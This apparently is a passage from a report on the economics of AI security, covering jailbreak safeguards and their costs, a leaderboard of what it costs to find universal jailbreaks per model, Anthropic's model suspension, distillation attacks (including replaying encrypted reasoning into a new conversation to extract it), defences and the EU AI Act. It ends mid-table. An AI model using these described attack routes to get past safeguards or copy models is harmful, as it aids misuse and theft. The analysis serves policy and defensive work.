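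The main reply to concerns about bias is that the tool is open source, and Promptfoo said it would stay that way after the sale. A company can read the tests, change the mix, or run garak and PyRIT as well. If OpenAI neglected attacks that its own models handle badly, other programmers could copy the code and add tests for them. This deals fairly well with bias in the published tests, but less well with bias in which new attacks the paid staff develop, because outsiders can't see what the staff chose not to work on.

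Independent testers have conflicts of interest too. Robust Intelligence sold both tests and protection before Cisco bought it, so an alarming test result could help it sell protection. Anderson's objection to laboratories that vendors choose and pay applies to independent firms as much as to OpenAI. Whether the tester profits from a particular result matters more to a buyer than who owns the tester, and large buyers can pay for a second opinion.

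A developer that charges extra for a guardrail earns less from it if the underlying model becomes harder to attack. Joshua Gans compared security firms to arms dealers for a similar reason. A model developer is in a stronger position than those firms because it can also affect how vulnerable its customers are.

This temptation is probably small, judging by the size of the two markets. Gartner expects customers to spend $59.2 billion on AI models in 2027 and $851 million on AI application security. Even a developer that sold all the models and all the protection would lose more from a 1.5 per cent drop in model sales than its entire revenue from application security. If customers hold back because they fear attacks, the developer should want the model to be as robust as possible and might well include the protection for free.

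That argument depends on customers being able to tell a robust model from a fragile one. If they cannot, a developer loses few sales by leaving its model fragile and can still earn extra revenue from guardrails. The argument also does not apply to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a jailbreak.

Developers also have an advantage in selling protection because they can build filters that read the model's internal state, as Anthropic did. Barring developers from the market would make such filters unavailable or more expensive. But a developer's filters aren't necessarily effective, as Chen and colleagues' tests of Google's Model Armor showed.

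Developers may have a similar conflict when they sell AI to defend ordinary software. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own code can also help a criminal find them, as Carlini and colleagues' search of browser extensions suggested. As attackers get better models, companies have more reason to pay for the same models to check their code first. The developer earns money from both attackers and defenders unless it can identify and refuse the attackers.

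Developers can reply that holding back would not remove the threat, since criminals could use a rival's model or a free one. This argument is good when several models are about equally capable, but much weaker when one developer's model is well ahead, because for a while that developer largely decides who can find the flaws. It could give the makers of widely used software early access at a low price, so they can repair the flaws before it sells the model to everyone.

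## Safeguards against jailbreaks at the leading AI developers

A developer whose model can find software flaws or explain how to make a weapon has to decide how much to spend on stopping customers from misusing it. The developer bears the burden of safeguards, which require computing and staff, delay releases and cause the model to refuse some harmless requests, but most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which lone attackers used chatbots to plan bombings, and a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram uses advanced models in its operations.

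Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million a year and halves a 1 per cent yearly chance that someone uses its model in an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The safeguard prevents an average of $250 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. If lawsuits, fines and lost customers would make the developer bear a tenth of the damage, the developer saves only $25 million a year and has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. To break even, it would have to expect to bear 40 per cent of the damage.

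Several pressures can raise the losses a developer expects from weak safeguards. A publicised attack could drive customers away, and victims can sue. Timm and colleagues cite a case from a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters. Engineers who dislike a careless release can leave for a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies on dangerous capabilities, so employees and journalists can point to a specific promise if either company breaks one, although a company can also rewrite its policy.

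Business customers probably put less pressure on developers to prevent jailbreaks than to prevent prompt injection. A bank loses nothing directly when a stranger jailbreaks the same model that runs its assistant, though it would be harmed if a government took the model off the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the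 next day (Bove, 2026, in Fortune).

Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the method only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It also says eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had an interest in playing down the episode.

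Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best public model during the suspension. A product that earns $10 billion a year would lose up to $520 million over 19 days, or less if customers switched to the company's older models. If a safeguard lowered the yearly chance of such a suspension by 15 percentage points, it would be worth up to $78 million to the developer in the earlier example. Adding the $25 million in avoided damages brings the total to as much as $103 million, just enough to justify the $100 million safeguard.

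Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Who pays for wrongful refusals

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also made the model's filters unusually strict, blocking many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In biology, it accepted a high number of wrongly blocked requests because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

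Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the filter in June, though the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so customers usually still get a reply.

Strict filters can also harm people outside the AI companies. Anthropic says it expects to block much of the everyday work of security professionals, such as testing a client's network by attacking it, until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. A tester who cannot use the best model may miss flaws that a criminal later finds.

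OpenAI argues for broad access to its model GPT-5.6, which its tests suggest is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The argument is reasonable for such a model, but OpenAI says the opportunity for defenders may narrow as models get better at attacking. Checking who users are would help give defenders access while keeping attackers out. Anthropic does this on a small scale by giving Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

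### The falling cost of running a safeguard

Guardrails were once expensive to run. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased computing by 23 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this cost and the wrongful refusals limited the system's use. Their tests of four designs show how the company reduced the cost.

| Design | Computing, compared with the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Customer requests refused |
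|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads each answer together with the request | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A first check inside the model, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system still added 23 per cent to computing costs, the last design would add about 0.8 per cent. A developer that spends $4 billion a year on computing to answer customers would then pay $32 million for the safeguard instead of $920 million. At that price, the cost of computing no longer justifies leaving a model unprotected, and wrongful refusals and staff costs probably matter more.

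The evidence that the last design saves computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is the most secure. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

### The price of testing

Anthropic paid red-teamers according to how many of eight forbidden questions their attack got the model to answer, with a top reward of $25,000 in some rounds and $35,000 in later ones. Nobody fully succeeded against the last design in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Even if the person who found the one serious weakness had received $35,000, the reward would have averaged only about $20 per hour of all participants' work, before any smaller rewards. Bounties are cheap for the developer because participants bear the risk of finding nothing, but this may put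 off skilled people who can earn a steady fee elsewhere.

The time a skilled attacker needs gives a rough estimate of what it costs to break a safeguard. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to at least $1,400. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

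A model's safeguards can be much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers put most of their early effort into biology, where misuse could be catastrophic and the forbidden requests form a narrow category. Cybersecurity misuse is harder to block because many harmless requests look like dangerous ones.

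Testing also has to cover the system that customers use. Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software errors can let attacks through even when the classifier works perfectly. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

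Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost a little over $1 million, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Governments add to this testing at public expense. This subsidy makes sense because most of the benefit of a safer model goes to the public.

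### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026, which measured how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for the best model of each of four developers. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

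The attacks were tested on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in any one domain.

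| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

An expert who already knew which techniques tended to work succeeded against Grok 4.5 with 77 per cent of combinations. The averages imply that the random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting staff time. Either developer could have afforded this test before release. Timm and colleagues say that other developers already use publicly described defences that would have stopped these attacks, which suggests that these two developers lacked a strong enough reason to adopt them.

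The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, taking into account that many of the successful attacks were near copies of each other.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
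| Grok 4.5 | $102 | More than $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | More than $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full results contradict this, because a random search found no universal jailbreak for it in biology. When an expert chose the attacks, the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none. Grok's developer had evidently worked on biology, the domain that worries governments most, and left the others about as weak as before, or weaker.

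The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below three in 1,000, and the figure is the cost of searching for a working attack at that rate. The figure is the same for both of the stronger models in every domain, so it mainly reflects the size of the test and cannot show which of the two is harder to break.

FAR.AI's result also does not apply to an attacker who learns from failures. FAR.AI used only static attacks, which are fixed in advance, because searching for new attacks against each live model would have cost too much across so many requests. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the group deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. The static attacks also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI broke that model in six hours,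 which would cost about $1,200 at $200 an hour. OpenAI's updates after AISI's test may explain part of the difference.

Cisco, which sells AI protection, tested 15 closed models and found a similar gap between simple and persistent attacks. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time, while attacks spread over several messages succeeded 24.68 per cent of the time. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.19 and 11.16 per cent.

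FAR.AI's counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Its automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers that human reviewers identified, and wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. But the graders didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues reply, citing newer research, that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

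FAR.AI had also previously tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the company, so Anthropic had already had a chance to fix weaknesses that FAR.AI's staff knew about. The ranking has some outside support from F5 (2026), a security company that sells AI protection, which put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own August ranking. The order can change quickly, though. In F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with a security score of 93.31, against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. F5 uses a different test, so this does not show how Grok 4.7 would do on FAR.AI's.

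### Attackers can choose the weakest model

An attacker can try another model if one refuses. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5 in chemistry, an attacker who only needed something Grok 4.5 could explain would still pay $102. If SpaceXAI instead raised Grok's protection to the level of Gemini's, the attacker's cost would triple to $307. The public therefore benefits most from spending on the least protected model that can meet the attacker's needs, but that model's developer may have the least interest in paying for it.

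In the earlier example, the $100 million safeguard prevents an average of $250 million in damage a year. If 70 per cent of the attackers it stops then succeed with a rival's model, it prevents only $75 million, less than it costs. If every developer of a comparable model adopted the same safeguard, blocked attackers could not switch to another such model, and each developer's safeguard could again prevent the full $250 million.

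A developer has almost the same incentive to prevent jailbreaks even if attackers succeed with another company's model instead, because it still avoids lawsuits and a government order. It may therefore pay for a safeguard that protects its reputation much more than it protects the public. A bank's defences may similarly push fraudsters towards other banks.

One developer's safeguards do the least good when attackers can switch to an equally capable model with weaker ones. An attacker who needs the best hacking model available gains little from a weak safeguard on a worse one, so the leading developer's spending on safeguards matters most. Switching also takes time and risks detection, and some people will give up or never try a second model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes attackers as racing to find a vulnerable model before they attract attention. The value of one developer's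 safeguards depends heavily on how many attackers switch, and nobody has good figures for that.

More capable models are not automatically better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest, and capability explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in resistance. It concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Investment that makes a weakly protected model more capable can therefore increase the risk.

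A developer with strong safeguards may want a common standard because it would make the developer's own spending more useful to the public and impose similar costs on its rivals. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and says it wants rules that apply equally to all leading developers. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI, though this would affect only companies that want government contracts.

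Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives a jailbreak a score of zero if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it also means that a careless developer can lower the severity of its rivals' jailbreaks by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. If governments used the scale to set penalties, they would need a separate rule for the developer that first made a harmful ability easy to obtain.

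### Models that anyone can download

For many attackers, the least protected alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply undo such a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Users can also switch off any filters, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write harmful test requests and sample answers. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused to do so. If researchers can get usable text on harmful subjects from a free model, some attackers can too, although the most dangerous requests may still require a more capable model.

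Open-weight models also suit people who sell unrestricted chatbots to criminals. Sellers who rely on a closed model have to keep finding new jailbreaks, because the developer can block each one as soon as it learns of it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared on hacking forums in 2023, ran on the free model GPT-J, according to its seller. Criminals who prefer a closed model can buy someone else's login, which makes closing the accounts of people who misuse the model less effective.

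The cost of jailbreaking the weakest closed model limits what jailbreak sellers can charge skilled buyers, who could find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 themselves for $58. Unskilled buyers might pay more, and a seller can spread the cost of one jailbreak over hundreds of them. Stronger safeguards on closed models would raise sellers' costs but might also bring them more customers.

Safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. If a comparable open-weight model appears six months later, a safeguard that prevents $250 million of damage a year will have prevented about $125 million by then. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which hospitals, software makers and governments can prepare. The buffer is much more useful if defenders act during it, for example by repairing the flaws that a new model can find. F5 reported in August 2026 that open-weight models were catching up with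 closed ones in capability while the gap in security stayed the same, so the buffer may be shrinking.

Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported early evidence that this can work without removing useful abilities, but said it was still unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. Developers lose few sales from such filtering if few customers need the missing knowledge. Filtering is also one of the few safeguards that do not depend on controlling the model after release.

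## Copying a model through its answers

A distillation attack hurts the developer whose model it copies, whereas the harm from a jailbreak falls mostly on other people. The attacker is usually another AI company competing for the same customers, so developers have their own financial reason to pay for protection.

### How the copying works

Developers regularly use distillation to make cheaper-to-run versions of their own models. A large model, the teacher, answers many questions, and engineers train a smaller one, the student, to give similar answers. An attacker does this with a competitor's model, without permission and usually in secret.

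Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese companies get access through resellers that control thousands of accounts. The resellers open these accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and some also use stolen login keys, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place.

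Attackers ask the teacher to solve coding or research tasks, invent practice tasks, or grade answers. They most want the reasoning the teacher writes out before it answers, because the final answer often leaves out steps that a student needs to learn. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out this reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

### What the attacker saves

Copying saves the most on hard problems. Suppose a student model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, at 1 cent per attempt. Each correct solution it can learn from then costs $10. If the teacher succeeds half the time at 10 cents per attempt, a correct solution costs 20 cents. On problems the student solves once in ten attempts, its own correct solutions cost 10 cents each, so copying saves nothing. A company far behind the leader therefore gains much more from copying than one that has nearly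 caught up.

The savings can also build up over successive rounds of training. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a model that solves more problems can learn from harder ones, so each round builds on the last. A company that copies the resulting model skips the earlier rounds.

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable's output as $50 per million tokens, so a 2,000-token reply costs ten cents. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost about $15 million. The real bill was probably much lower. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that Chinese companies buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

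The cost of building the same abilities independently is harder to estimate. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model covers only the final training run. The agencies call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation, but DeepSeek probably paid little for that data. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to the company, which would cost $15,000 at Fable's price. Even a hundred times as many would cost only $1.5 million. The $5.6 million figure also omits a larger cost, the money American developers spent to build a model that could give such answers.

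### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). OpenAI later told a congressional committee, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had hidden their requests behind outside routing services. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic has published the largest counts.

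| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
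| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Some of the growth may come from better detection, as with sellers' statistics on face-verification attacks. The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. This improved their products immediately, whether or not they also used the answers for training. It also exposed customers' documents and passwords to a company they had not chosen.

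Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, but Chinese documents offer some support. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Reuters found that researchers in China use American models to produce training data and that companies have developed software to automate the work. These documents show that the practice is common, but they do not identify who controlled a particular account.

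OpenAI linked a July 2026 campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded and that it was unsure whether one group was behind them all.

The US agencies' advisory names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so the claim can only apply to later versions. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 and again from July, the month Moonshot denied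 that K3 came from distillation. That probably left time for late adjustments to K3, but not for its main training.

Moonshot credits K3's improvement to changes to its design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back its AI companies.

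The US government has mostly issued warnings and shared information. In April, the White House promised in a memo to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. In July, the treasury secretary threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. By mid-October, the government had not added any company to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

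### Why developers pay

Suppose copying helps a rival match a developer's model three months sooner, and the developer loses 10 per cent of its sales during that time. For a product that earns $10 billion a year, the loss is $250 million. The developer benefits directly from preventing some of that loss, so it does not need a law or a scandal to make it act.

Blocking distillers also costs sales, because some of them pay. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Fable's output price, a trillion tokens would bring in $50 million, though much of the traffic was probably billed at lower prices. Cloud companies and resellers that offer several developers' models also earn money from this traffic but lose little when a rival copies a model, so they have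 less reason to investigate a customer who spends a lot.

A developer that stops an attacker from copying its model still faces a stronger rival if the attacker copies another one instead. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Although a developer at least avoids blame when a jailbreaker goes elsewhere, it gains less from driving away a copier unless its older models and other developers' models are protected too. It therefore has a reason to help other developers protect theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shared their findings with other AI companies and the government.

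The quality of the defences shows how strong this private motive is. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic describing its anti-distillation system as "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI also say the work serves the public, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

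### The defences and their cost to honest customers

The simplest defences look for unusual use. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night. The US agencies list constant use without idle periods as a warning sign, along with new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. But the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual in a single account. To find such accounts, a developer has to link them through shared payment methods and similar timing and questions.

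Usage limits work better when a model has few customers. If copying a classifier takes 100,000 queries and each account can send 1,000 a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account, but can finish within a day by sending five queries from each of 20,000 accounts. Developers therefore add identity checks. Anthropic can ask users it suspects to prove who they are and bans those who do not, but honest customers who value their privacy may leave.

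Anthropic also uses classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly block less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, a developer receiving a billion honest requests a day would wrongly block a million of them. If distillers sent 3 million requests and the classifier caught them all, a quarter of the blocked requests would be honest. If the defence deterred distillers so that they sent only 100,000, more than 90 per cent would be honest. A successful defence can therefore seem increasingly unfair to customers even though its error rate stays the same. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This discourages repeated attempts but means that some honest customers pay for refused requests.

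Hiding the reasoning protects the most valuable data. Claude shows customers a summary, and OpenAI's models return the reasoning in encrypted form so that a later request can continue from it. Attackers got around the encryption without breaking it by saving the encrypted reasoning, starting a new conversation, and asking the model to write it out. Independent researchers showed in July that a similar method worked on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, with a weaker model revealing the reasoning of a stronger one from the same company. The companies then fixed the vulnerability. One of Anthropic's fixes stops new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which forced some honest developers to change their software.

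Hiding a model's reasoning also helps protect it from distillers who buy records of other people's conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records of exchanges with Claude. Limits on SenseTime's own accounts could not prevent this, but records that contain only summaries of the reasoning are less useful for training.

A developer can also make answers less useful to copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how a model chooses its words so that a student model learns less from its reasoning. The US agencies suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers and, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), also recommend switching suspects to weaker models without telling them. The secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggered the defence. But an honest customer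 whom the developer wrongly suspects gets worse answers at full price and has no way to complain, so customers can't be sure of the quality of the model they are paying for.

Watermarks may help a developer prove copying, but they do not prevent it. The developer gives its model a slight, secret preference for certain words and then checks whether a rival's model has picked it up. An attacker can weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu has already used Claude to clean up the reasoning it had collected.

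Developers build most of their defenses against copying themselves because the work requires access to customers' conversations and payment records and to the model's training. An outside seller would also have only a handful of possible customers. The main exception is identity checks, which face-verification companies already sell. Most spending on these defenses therefore falls outside Gartner's market estimate.

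Smaller firms face the same threat of model stealing with fewer resources. It was among the attacks most feared by the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, point out that the law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner has no legal protection once a model leaks. They found 97 papers on copying models' behaviour, but the tests differed so much that researchers could compare only a small share of the attacks. A firm would struggle to work out from these papers how many queries it can safely allow.

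Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that its new defences cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies tested their own defences, and people often find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. Anthropic expects the contest with distillers to continue and says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new defences. One lab has previously tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

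### How much copying matters

Copying helps most in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a finished base model to reason and use tools. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power would do more to delay major new ones. VOA also cites a source familiar with Moonshot who said that losing access to foreign data centres could at least double the company's usual six-month gap between major releases. This suggests that distillation is a valuable supplement to Moonshot's work but not the core of it.

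The new defences could help test how heavily Chinese models depended on copied reasoning, because models that relied on it should improve more slowly once they lose that source. Zhipu's next model, expected in November, is late. But a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and one source told Reuters the rule could push the release into 2027, so it is impossible to tell from the delay which measure mattered more.

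It is also unclear whether copying is always an attack. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered it a breach of their terms of service. Using stolen cards and passwords is fraud, whatever the attacker does with the answers. A company that pays for its own account and trains a rival model on the answers has broken its contract with the seller, but it is much less clear that this is theft. The agencies' list of models for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use.

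Critics also accuse American developers of double standards because they trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) makes this criticism and cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to create early training data. Moonshot gives that model away, so the cases differ, but both companies saved money by learning from a competitor's work.

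Developers have commercial and political reasons to publicise distillation. Free Chinese models threaten their sales, so they benefit if customers and politicians think those models are copies. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress does not show that the limits have failed, because that progress depends partly on American models and on the chips needed to copy them. These interests are a reason to doubt the largest claims about how much copying contributes, but a weaker reason to doubt that copying happens, because the Chinese documents are evidence of it and Anthropic gave up paying customers to stop it.

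## Demand created by law and by insurers

A developer has its own reasons to stop a rival from copying its model, but a company that sells recruitment software has less reason to protect honest applicants who lose out when others trick the software. A law can strengthen that incentive by requiring tests, threatening fines or letting victims sue. An insurer can do so by charging more for an untested system or refusing to cover it.

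### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, lending, education and policing, to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they work (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their makers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial examples, attacks that extract confidential information, and flaws in the model. The article sets no minimum score and requires only that protection suit the circumstances and the risks.

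*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for a model's behaviour both under attack and when data changes naturally. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. A company may therefore give the work of defending models against attacks to its security team, which in many firms seldom talks to the people who build the models.

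Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that could contribute to large-scale harm such as biological or cyber attacks. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, their developers must attack their own models to find serious risks, document the tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. An explanatory passage mentions theft of the model and ways of getting around safety measures, which include jailbreaks. Developers may use outside testers or do the testing themselves, so they still have the conflict of interest that comes from paying for their own examination.

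Many company assistants are not fully covered by either article. A program that summarises office email is usually not high-risk, so Article 15 would not have required Microsoft to prevent EchoLeak, an attack that steals data through a single email. Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model, but the weakness was partly in how Copilot handled links and images.

### The delay and a new ban

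In July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley sets out the dates.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
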